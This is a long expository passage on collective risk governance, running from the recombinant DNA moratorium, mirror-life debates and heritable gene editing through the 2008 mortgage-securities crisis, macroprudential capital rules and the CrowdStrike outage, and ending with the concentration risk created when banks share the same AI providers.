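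In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would splice DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into DNA that copies itself inside cells. The signatories wrote that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never be done as a result. They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much to invent the technique.

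The letter had no legal force, and many scientists protested. Even so, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. Its narrow scope and short duration probably helped. Most work with DNA could continue, and the signatories had called for an international meeting early the following year to decide what to do next.

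### Asilomar and containment

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, together with some lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists had almost no data on the hazards of recombinant DNA research, but most agreed that it should resume under safeguards. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set the rule that containment should be stronger where the suspected hazard was greater.

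The organisers sorted experiments into four levels, with precautions ranging from ordinary laboratory hygiene to airlocks and showers on the way out. For the riskier experiments, researchers would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Airlocks and weakened bacteria seldom fail for the same reason, so one can back up the other, unlike the generators in Fukushima's basement, which the same flood disabled. A few experiments, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous germs, remained off limits. Berg and colleagues called the ratings interim and expected to revise them up or down with experience.

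This was a reasonable way to handle a novel risk. The scientists could not estimate how likely an accident was, but they could rank experiments by how bad an accident might be, start with strict rules and loosen them later. This approach depended on someone having the authority to loosen them.

### Who the guidelines bound

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976, after scientists had relied on voluntary restraint alone for just under two years. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists" by then, while several towns threatened to write their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, held heated hearings and set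 up its own committee to inspect laboratories.

At first the guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers, who could lose their grants for breaking them. Other federal agencies then applied the guidelines to the research they supported. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the field, several of which would have covered all researchers, but scientists lobbied hard against the bills and none passed.

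Sources differ on whether private laboratories complied voluntarily. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, reports that most industries chose to follow the rules. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, federal agencies compelled them. Fredrickson's account fits Johnson's better, at least for the early years. He writes that officials turned to the existing powers of the Food and Drug Administration and other regulators only when NIH revised the guidelines at the end of 1978.

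### Loosening the rules

Fredrickson writes that the guidelines needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in most laboratories, was to cause an epidemic. NIH had also included no procedure for changing the rules, so they barely changed for two and a half years while the science advanced.

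Opponents of the research sued to block an experiment meant to measure the risk, but a court refused to stop it in March 1978. For the experiment, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice, which rarely became infected. Other laboratories had meanwhile done thousands of experiments without harming anyone, and NIH relaxed the rules in steps, most of which Johnson lists.

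| Date | Change to the US guidelines |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Many experiments exempt, less containment for others, and a procedure for future changes |
| January 1980 | Less containment for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies |
| July 1981 | Research with K-12 exempt |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

In 1981, David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code. The NIH committee in charge of the guidelines voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory.

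The absence of accidents doesn't show that the moratorium prevented any, since the danger now appears to have been small. Some laboratories lost months of work to the moratorium and more to the guidelines. But the public got a check on the danger before the technique spread, and biologists got common rules that helped them avoid a patchwork of local bans.

### When companies entered

Hardly any companies worked with recombinant DNA in 1974. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that inventors could patent living organisms, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria. NIH had little power over companies that took no federal money, because they had no grants to lose. Companies also worried about trade secrets, because the NIH committee worked largely in public and the agency had limited power to keep what they submitted confidential.

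The Asilomar organisers had foreseen serious problems if industry used the technique on a large scale. They had also postponed experiments with more than 10 litres of bacteria that made potentially harmful products. But by the time companies wanted large tanks, the evidence about the risks had become reassuring. A Senate bill of January 1980 would have required companies to tell the government about their genetic engineering, but Congress did not act on it. The companies' voluntary compliance was therefore never seriously tested by a profitable product that looked dangerous.

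### What Asilomar left out

Critics objected that scientists had decided for everyone else what counted as a risk. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest in letting NIH regulate research that it also paid for. The Asilomar meeting had admitted journalists but given the public no say. Fredrickson partly remedied this by holding a public hearing on the draft guidelines in February 1976, though many scientists resented the hearing. In 1978 the health secretary added more lay members to the NIH committee. Fredrickson feared they would not understand the science but later supported the change because it eased political tension.

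Asilomar also dealt with accidents, not deliberate misuse. Berg later replied that weapons and the genetic alteration of people were still far off in 1975, whereas laboratories needed safety rules at once. That is a fair defence of a four-day meeting. The NIH committee had less excuse in June 1982, when it declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons because a 1972 international treaty already covered it. The committee was relying for protection on a treaty that had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, was secretly using genetic engineering in a weapons programme. A condition on American research grants would not have stopped that programme either.

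### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms should function normally internally, but immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria might not recognise it, because they identify their targets largely by shape.

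In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) concluded that mirror bacteria could probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. With few natural enemies, the bacteria might also spread through soil and water like an invasive species and keep reinfecting their hosts. The 38 scientists who signed the paper could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species. They called the analysis uncertain and said most of them had been sceptical at first. Some had wanted to make mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards mirror cells before she changed her mind, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

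The signatories judged that the ability to make such an organism was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) still put that ability 10 to 30 years away.

Adamala and colleagues did not think containment would be enough. Laboratories have accidents even at the highest safety level, and somebody could remove the safeguards from a deliberately weakened strain or copy the method without them. They therefore called for a ban on research aimed at making mirror bacteria and asked funders to say publicly that they would not support it. They also wanted limits on a few of the steps that come closest to making a living mirror cell. They proposed no new restrictions on research into single mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make longer-lasting drugs.

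Existing biosafety rules are poorly suited to mirror life. *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* (Tucholski, 2026) argues that cells built from scratch expose the limits of oversight based on known organisms and genetic sequences. A mirror bacterium would be an extreme case, because it would have no natural relative on any list of dangerous germs.

### The response in 2025 and 2026

Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement there that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two signatories of the *Science* paper wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research with that goal had stopped. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. The US National Academies also held a workshop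 in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit led by one of the paper's signatories.

Funders and scientific bodies differed in how strictly they responded to mirror life. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders refused to pay for work aimed at creating it. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that no major scientific body had imposed one.

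Governments and international bodies have mostly published advice. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommends clear red lines and suggests a dedicated global forum. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) lists an explanatory article from the World Health Organization and a British government commitment to work on the risks. It also lists a joint statement by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association that mirror organisms should never exist. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened an international group to draft policy recommendations, but none of these steps binds a laboratory that funds its own research.

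### The scientists who object

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is the best-known critic of calls for broad restrictions. His laboratory is trying to build a mirror-image version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins. He told *MIT Technology Review*, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think it is premature to halt early research that could have medical benefits. Smithsonian magazine reports that he also thinks mirror enzymes could be used to break down plastic, though he concedes that some mirror molecules could be toxic or become pollutants. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, thinks the risks are worth considering but warned against restricting research "too early", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

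Like the other side, Adamala and colleagues think mirror organisms are far off and want work on mirror molecules to continue. The two sides disagree mainly about intermediate steps such as the mirror ribosome, which might make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also bring mirror cells closer. Fady would prefer that nobody built one, but he could accept its use for manufacturing outside cells if scientists promised never to put it into a living organism or a synthetic cell.

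The evidence for the danger is also uneven. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but it is less certain that the immune system would miss them. Some researchers note that the immune system relies partly on sugar structures whose handedness varies between species, so it may cope better than the warning implies. Laboratories could test immune responses to single mirror molecules without making anything that reproduces, and Fady wants this done next. Reassuring results could weaken the case for a ban but not settle it, because nobody can repeat Rowe and Martin's experiment with a whole mirror bacterium without building what the warning is meant to prevent.

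Some of the argument is about funding. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) notes that mainstream public funders supported the early research, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk have backed much of the campaign against it. That may help explain why mirror life gets so much attention compared with other hazards, but it doesn't affect how an immune system would respond to mirror organisms.

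### Why holding back cost so little

Mirror bacteria have no commercial market and little practical use. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* describes interest in them as academic and says that chemists can already make the mirror molecules that medicine might need. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate creating mirror life would cost $500 million to $1 billion. Few laboratories could spend that much without a large funder, and past work depended on public money. In 2019, for example, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project to design and build mirror cells.

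A laboratory that went ahead alone would therefore gain little except fame, and it would anger its colleagues. Unlike DuPont, which gave up a profitable business when it stopped making CFCs, these scientists gave up a research ambition. In terms of the Collingridge dilemma, mirror life is still at the stage when people can easily change course but know little about the harm it could do.

That stage may not last. The UN board expects further progress to lower the cost and widen the range of people who might try. The two signatories writing in Think Global Health argue that self-restraint is not enough, because a determined group would be hard to stop once the technology was within reach.

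### The gene-edited children of 2018

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on, shows what can happen when a technique is already feasible. UNESCO's bioethics committee opposed such changes in 2015 (UN News, 2015). That December, an international meeting of scientists in Washington called it irresponsible to go ahead before researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed.

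In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him. The medical case was weak, because doctors already had safer ways to keep a father's HIV from reaching his child. Chinese guidelines had forbidden the procedure since 2003 but set no criminal penalty. Investigators found that He had forged an ethics approval and raised his own money, so no funder could refuse him. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none had stopped him. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021.

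He needed only a common laboratory tool and the help of a fertility clinic, which many other researchers could have found. If each laboratory able to do something forbidden had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that none would do it that year would be 99% with ten such laboratories and 37% with a thousand. Condemnation afterwards may deter the next researcher, but it cannot undo a birth or recall an organism that has spread.

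Scientists and politicians are still asking for firmer rules on heritable editing. A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) urged member states to ban pregnancies with edited embryos, according to the assembly's *Heritable genome editing in human beings*. In 2025 three societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium, according to Telegraft Hub's *Call for a 10-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing* (2025). That year an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether doctors could edit embryos safely. Its potential customers include parents who carry serious genetic diseases.

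## Mortgage securities and the 2008 financial crisis

Biologists could easily give up mirror bacteria because nobody was making money from them, but American mortgage securities were very profitable, and most banks kept making them until the buyers disappeared in 2007. Many of the securities had the highest credit rating, which depended on an estimate of how likely the underlying loans were to default together. That estimate was much too low. The resulting losses nearly brought down the world's largest banks, and regulators have since added rules for the financial system as a whole.

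### How risky loans became top-rated securities

To make a mortgage security, a bank buys several thousand home loans and transfers them to a separate legal entity. The entity sells bonds and pays the investors out of the homeowners' monthly payments. If every bond had an equal claim on those payments, each would be about as risky as the average loan, so banks rank the bonds in classes called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the highest loses nothing until losses have wiped out the tranches below it.

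Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the effect with two bonds. Each pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and each has a 10% chance of defaulting. A bank pools them and sells a junior and a senior claim on the pool, each promising $1. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, both happen with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the senior claim is much safer than either bond. If the bonds always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time, as often as each bond does alone.

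For cases in between, let p be the chance that a bond defaults and r the correlation between the two defaults, as in the earlier formula for an insurance pool. The chance that both default is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

| Correlation between defaults | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two chances in each row add up to 20%. A higher correlation does not change the expected loss on the whole pool, but it moves some of that loss from the junior claim to the senior one, whose buyers paid for safety.

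Pooling more bonds produces more claims that are safe. With three independent bonds that each have a 10% chance of default, and three ranked claims on the pool, the top claim fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the bottom one 27.1%. Two of the three claims are therefore safer than the bonds themselves. By 2007, about 60% of securities of this general type worldwide were rated AAA, the highest rating, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

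### Pooling the junior claims again

A junior claim that fails 19% of the time is hard to sell. But the bank can take two such claims from separate pools, combine them and split the combined pool into a new junior and a new senior claim. The new senior claim fails only if each of the original pools has at least one default. The probability of that is 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6%, if all four bonds are independent, but again 10% if they always default together. Bankers call a security made from a pool of other debts a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO.

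Four bonds are too few to show how a second round of pooling magnifies mistakes, so Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. They gave each bond a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and assumed that investors would recover half their money from a defaulted bond. The correlation between bonds was 0.2 within each pool and zero across pools. The middle tranche of each pool absorbed losses between 6% and 12% of the pool's value. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool, divided it in the same way and changed one assumption at a time. The table leaves out the plus and minus signs that agencies attach to ratings.

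| Tranche | Original assumptions | Correlation 0.4 | Default chance 7.5% | Default chance 10% | Default chance 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, senior | AAA | A | AAA | A | BBB |
| Second round, middle | AAA | B | BBB | too risky to rate | too risky to rate |
| Second round, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

A middle tranche is a thin slice of a mortgage pool that goes from intact to worthless as the pool's losses rise from 6% to 12%. A second pool made of such tranches looks very safe as long as most of them stay intact. Once a common cause leads to heavy losses in many of them, little is left to protect even the second pool's senior investors.

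Banks built most CDOs issued shortly before the crisis mainly from lower tranches of securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor or short credit records. In *Collateral Damage*, Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012) counted 727 such CDOs, worth $641 billion when issued. Demand for subprime bonds with the modest rating BBB was so strong that $64 billion of them became $140 billion of CDO collateral. This was possible because a CDO could sell a credit default swap on a bond instead of owning the bond. The seller receives regular premiums and covers the loss if the bond defaults, so any number of CDOs could bear the loss on one bond.

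### An assumption of 0.3

Three rating agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, had to estimate how strongly defaults on different mortgage securities would be correlated. They had little evidence, since few such securities had ever defaulted and house prices had not fallen sharply across the whole country since the 1930s. According to MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, S&P chose a correlation of 0.3 for two securities backed by the same type of loan. It already used that figure for two companies in the same industry. Moody's used something close to it. (The figure applied to hidden variables in the agencies' models, and the correlation it implied between actual defaults was lower.)

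At the time, a correlation of 0.3 looked cautious. An estimate based on losses in American mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002 had been 0.06. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that a figure of 0.5 would have made it unprofitable to build CDOs from BBB tranches. Around 2006, a few specialists at one agency estimated the correlation from the underlying mortgages and got about 0.8. They never wrote this up, because they thought their method was crude and other staff were responsible for rating these CDOs.

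The agencies also counted the benefit of diversification twice. One group of analysts rated the mortgage securities and gave credit for mixing loans from different regions. A second group rated the CDOs, accepted the first group's ratings and gave credit for diversification again. This further mixing did little to reduce the main remaining danger, a nationwide fall in house prices.

MacKenzie compares the default rates that S&P's model assumed in June 2006 with what had happened by July 2009 to subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

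| Original rating | Assumed three-year default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

These are first-round securities, and hardly any of those rated AAA had defaulted, although many had lost that rating. The CDOs did far worse because banks had built many of them from the BBB tranches. Cordell and colleagues estimated that the senior AAA bonds of such CDOs issued in 2006 and 2007 would lose over 70% of their value on average. They estimated losses across all 727 CDOs at $420 billion, about 65% of the amount issued.

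The rating agencies made other mistakes besides the correlation assumption. In March 2007 Fitch told an investment firm that its model assumed house prices would keep rising, and that the model would break down completely if they fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period. The agencies also did not always follow their models. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* analysed 916 CDOs and found that the AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than one agency's own model implied. The CDOs with the biggest adjustments later performed worse.

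Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. MacKenzie doubts that this explains most of the failure. He cites an estimate that the share of mortgage securities rated below AAA shrank by about a fifth between mid-2005 and mid-2007, after adjusting for loan quality. That change is small compared with the error in S&P's assumptions, since actual default rates were mostly more than a hundred times what it had assumed.

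### Why each bank looked sound

Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) were supposed to spread the risk of mortgages among many investors, but much of it stayed with the banks. The safest tranches, rated AAA, paid so little interest that outsiders seldom wanted them. International rules let banks hold half as much capital (their owners' money) against AAA securities as against other investment-grade securities, so banks kept many of these tranches or paid insurers such as AIG to cover them. According to MacKenzie, banks suffered at least half of an estimated $290 billion of losses on CDOs made from mortgage and similar securities, and insurers suffered another 20 to 25%. Citigroup alone wrote off $34.1 billion, and AIG $33.2 billion.

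Supervisors checked whether each bank had enough capital for its own risks. This approach did not account for how similar the banks' assets were or what would happen if all the banks tried to become safer at once.

Suppose ten banks each own $100 billion of the same security, financed with $95 billion of debt and $5 billion of capital, and each wants its capital to be at least 5% of its assets. Then the price of the security falls by 1%. Each bank now has $99 billion of assets and $4 billion of capital, a ratio of about 4%. To get back to 5%, it has to sell $19 billion of the security and repay debt. Suppose also that every $10 billion of sales lowers the price by another 0.1%, and that a bank can finish selling before the price moves. If only one bank sells, its ratio recovers to about 4.8%, and the lower price reduces the other nine banks' ratios to about 3.9%. If all ten sell, the price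 drops by a further 1.9% and each bank's ratio falls to about 3.2%, lower than before it sold anything.

The underlying mistake is the fallacy of composition, the assumption that a system is safe because each part of it is, or that what protects one firm would protect all of them. In *CoVaR*, Adrian and Brunnermeier give the example of hoarding cash, which may be prudent for one bank but bad for the system. Something similar happened in June 2007, when the investment bank Merrill Lynch seized $850 million of CDOs from two failing hedge funds. It could sell them only for about 20% of their face value, and banks around the world had to reconsider what their own CDOs were worth.

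Some people saw trouble coming, but a bank that held back lost business to its rivals. In July 2007 Chuck Prince, the head of Citigroup, said of the boom in cheap loans for corporate takeovers, "As long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." The specialist investors who had traditionally bought BBB mortgage tranches studied the loans carefully. By 2005 and 2006 CDOs were buying about 90% of new BBB tranches instead, so the specialists' caution no longer restrained lenders. Even bets against subprime mortgages fed the boom for a while, because hedge funds made them by buying credit default swaps, and banks packaged the sellers' side of those swaps into more CDOs.

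### Capital rules for the whole system

After the crisis, regulators adopted macroprudential policy, which aims at the stability of the whole financial system instead of the soundness of individual firms. It also deals with a collective action problem. A bank that built up spare capital during a boom would earn less than its rivals, but a rule can require all banks to do so.

The countercyclical capital buffer is the clearest example. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking rules, introduced it in 2010. National authorities can require banks to hold extra capital of up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The Committee's guide starts from the gap between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and the long-run trend of that ratio. If the gap is between 2 and 10 percentage points,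 the suggested buffer is

2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

At a gap of 6 points, the formula gives a buffer of 1.25%, so a bank with $400 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $5 billion of capital. Banks normally get a year to meet an increase, but authorities can cut the buffer at once when losses occur, which gives banks room to keep lending. Officials use the formula as a guide and can depart from it.

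The largest banks also face a permanent capital surcharge, because the failure of any one of them would hurt many others. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes a list of about 30 such banks each year. Supervisors score each bank on its size, links to other firms, complexity, cross-border business and how hard its services would be to replace, giving each factor equal weight. The score determines the surcharge, which ranges from 1% to 3.5% of risk-weighted assets. The surcharge is meant to make a bank about half as likely to fail as another bank whose failure would do half as much damage.

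System-wide stress tests estimate what would happen to many banks in the same hypothetical recession. In the spring of 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. They set each shortfall in dollars instead of as a ratio, so that banks had to raise new capital and could not comply by cutting loans and selling assets. The Federal Reserve has continued to test large banks regularly, and since 2020 each bank's capital requirement has depended partly on how much capital it loses in the test.

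### Measuring a firm's contribution to system risk

Banks commonly describe their own risk by value at risk, or VaR, the loss that they expect not to exceed with a given probability. A bank with a weekly VaR of 12% at the 99% level expects to lose more than 12% in only one week out of a hundred. In symbols, if Xᵢ is the loss of bank i and q is 99%,

Pr(Xᵢ ≤ VaRᵢ) = q

CoVaR is the VaR of the whole financial system given that one firm is in a particular condition:

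Pr(X_system ≤ CoVaR, given the condition of firm i) = q

Adrian and Brunnermeier, who first circulated the idea in September 2008, define a firm's contribution to system risk as the difference between two such values. One assumes that the firm's loss is at its VaR, and the other that the firm is having a median week:

ΔCoVaRᵢ = CoVaR(Xᵢ = VaRᵢ) − CoVaR(Xᵢ = medianᵢ)

Adrian and Brunnermeier estimate a firm's ΔCoVaR from share prices. They use a regression to find how much the system's VaR rises for each percentage point the firm loses, then multiply that slope by the difference between the firm's VaR and its median loss. Suppose two firms each have a median loss of zero. A bank with a VaR of 12% and a slope of 0.25 has a ΔCoVaR of 3 percentage points. A speculative fund with a VaR of 20% and a slope of 0.05 has a ΔCoVaR of only 1 point, though it is the riskier firm to own. Using data from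 the end of 2006, Adrian and Brunnermeier found only a weak link among real firms between risk in isolation and contribution to system risk.

The measure also picks up small firms that are alike. If regulators split a dangerous bank into ten identical small ones, each would have the same ΔCoVaR in percentage terms as the original, because all ten would get into trouble at the same time. Adrian and Brunnermeier call such firms "systemic as a herd".

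Risk tends to build up while markets are calm, so Adrian and Brunnermeier also made a forward-looking version based on features such as size, debt and reliance on short-term funding. Its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that firms showed during the crisis, which is a useful warning but leaves most of the outcome unexplained. ΔCoVaR is also a statistical association, so a high value may mean that a firm spreads losses or merely that it suffers from the same shocks as other firms. Adrian and Brunnermeier advise regulators not to use it as an explicit target or the basis for a tax. Their caution is sensible, since researchers at the European Central Bank have found signs that some banks trim their activities at the end of the year, when supervisors measure the scores used to set the surcharges.

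### The market stress of 2020

Some of the best evidence on buffers comes from Spain, which from 2000 made banks set aside money in good years to cover later loan losses. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues (2017) compared firms whose banks had larger reserves with firms whose banks had smaller ones. During the crisis, firms received about 9 percentage points more credit for each extra percentage point of buffer their banks held, and they were also more likely to survive. But the reserves were small compared with the losses from Spain's property crash, and Spain still borrowed about €41 billion from European partners to rescue its banks.

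In March 2020 the pandemic gave the new international rules their first large test. The Bank of England cut its countercyclical buffer from 1% to zero and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. The United States had never raised its buffer above zero, so it had nothing to release. Its largest banks nevertheless had common equity of about 12% of risk-weighted assets, up from about 5% in early 2009. None of them needed a rescue, even though companies drew heavily on their credit lines. Governments were also guaranteeing loans and supporting wages, so it is unclear how the banks would have coped without this help.

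The worst trouble came from outside the banks. Investors withdrew about 30% of the money in one class of American money market funds within two weeks, and hedge funds and others sold US government bonds to raise cash. The Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of these bonds in roughly a month to steady the market.

### The bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 because of losses on very safe bonds. It had bought long-term government-backed bonds when interest rates were low, and their market value fell when rates rose. By the end of 2022, its unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, almost as much as its capital. Many of its depositors were technology companies that shared the same investors and followed the same news, and nearly all their money was above the deposit insurance limit. On 9 March they withdrew $42 billion,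 about a quarter of the bank's deposits. To stop the run from spreading, the government guaranteed all deposits at the bank and at Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. American banks then had a total of about $620 billion in unrealised losses on securities.

Supervisors had not classed Silicon Valley Bank among the most important banks. In 2018 Congress had raised the asset threshold at which the strictest rules apply automatically from $50 billion to $250 billion, and the bank was not due to take its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. The test might not have helped, since the 2022 scenario combined a deep recession with low interest rates. Using a common scenario lets supervisors compare banks, but any danger missing from it goes unexamined at every bank.

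Credit Suisse is a harder case for defenders of the new rules. It was on the list of the most important banks, met the surcharge and reported common equity of 14.1% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022, comfortably above its requirement. After years of scandals and losses, its capital did not stop customers from losing trust and withdrawing their money. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take it over, with public guarantees. The merger left Switzerland with one larger bank in place of two, and UBS's international surcharge rose from 1% to 1.5%.

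### Unused buffers and lenders outside the rules

Critics say buffers are rarely released and banks are reluctant to use them. Before the pandemic, many countries had set the countercyclical buffer at or near zero because the credit guide showed no boom. They therefore had little to cut. Banks can legally run down several of their other buffers, but doing so limits the dividends they can pay and may alarm investors. The Basel Committee found some evidence that banks with little capital above their requirements lent less during the pandemic than other banks.

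Some shocks arrive without a credit boom beforehand, so the usual response is to keep the countercyclical buffer above zero in ordinary times, which gives authorities a requirement they can relax when a shock comes. Britain adopted this approach, and its buffer returned to 2% in July 2023. Some banks object that this is simply a higher permanent requirement. The objection would be fair if authorities failed to release the buffer, but Britain and several other countries released theirs promptly in 2020.

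Another criticism is that strict rules for banks push lending to firms that the rules don't cover. Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek (2014) studied British capital requirements between 1998 and 2007. When the regulator raised them, the affected banks lent less, but branches of foreign banks outside its control replaced about a third of the lost lending. Funds, insurers and other non-bank institutions now hold about half of the world's financial assets.

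Defenders of the rules answer that a leak of one-third still leaves two-thirds of the effect. They add that some of these lenders are safer owners of risky loans than banks, because their investors can't demand their money back overnight. This is less true of funds that borrow heavily. In September 2022, British pension funds that had borrowed to invest in government bonds had to sell them as prices fell. The sales pushed prices down further, until the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds.

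The Bank of England has since tried to test banks and other institutions together. About 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms described how they would react to the same severe market shock, and the Bank checked whether their plans were compatible. The results, published in November 2024, showed that some funds expected to borrow more from banks that did not intend to lend more.

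## Banks that share the same software, cloud and AI providers

Banks that own very different assets can stop working at the same time if they run the same software. On 19 July 2024, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike accidentally sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and many bank employees could not log in.

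### The update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon program checks computers for signs of intrusion. It runs in the core of Windows, where attackers can't easily switch it off but where one error can crash the whole computer. The company updates it with small files that describe new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file sent that morning used 21 input fields, while the program on customers' machines was built to handle 20. When the program tried to read the 21st value, it went past the end of the list in memory and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike's checking tool had accepted 21 fields, and none of the company's tests included a file that actually used the last one.

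CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already received it crashed every time they restarted, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, and said the disruption was so large because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services (Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*). By 29 July about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online, according to its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

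The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Health care lost $1.94 billion of that, finance $1.15 billion and airlines $0.86 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) explains that Parametrix expected insurers to pay only 10 to 20% of the total because many companies' policies had deductibles and low limits. Even so, CIO Dive reported that the outage might be the worst single loss in 20 years of cyber insurance.

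Careful customers could have done little to prevent the CrowdStrike crash. They could hold back new versions of the Falcon program and test them on a few machines first, but CrowdStrike sent the small update files to everyone at once. A bank could have bought its security software elsewhere, but a rival's product might have had a similar weakness. CrowdStrike could easily have prevented most of the damage by sending the faulty file to 1% of the machines and waiting an hour, so that about 85,000 computers crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since started to release such files in stages and to let customers delay them.

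### Shared suppliers and similar models

Monoculture means that many users depend on the same product, supplier or model, so one fault reaches them all. AI can create it in two ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

Banks may depend on the same provider, which can break down or come under attack. One bank might use a provider's model to detect fraud while another uses it to draft loan decisions. These tasks are unrelated, but both would stop if the provider's data centre failed. A second supplier would protect against this.

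Banks may also use models that make the same mistakes. Two banks could each run a copy of the same freely available model on their own computers, without relying on an outside provider, and still turn down the same good borrowers or sell the same bonds at the same time. Adding a second supplier reduces this risk only if its model makes different mistakes.

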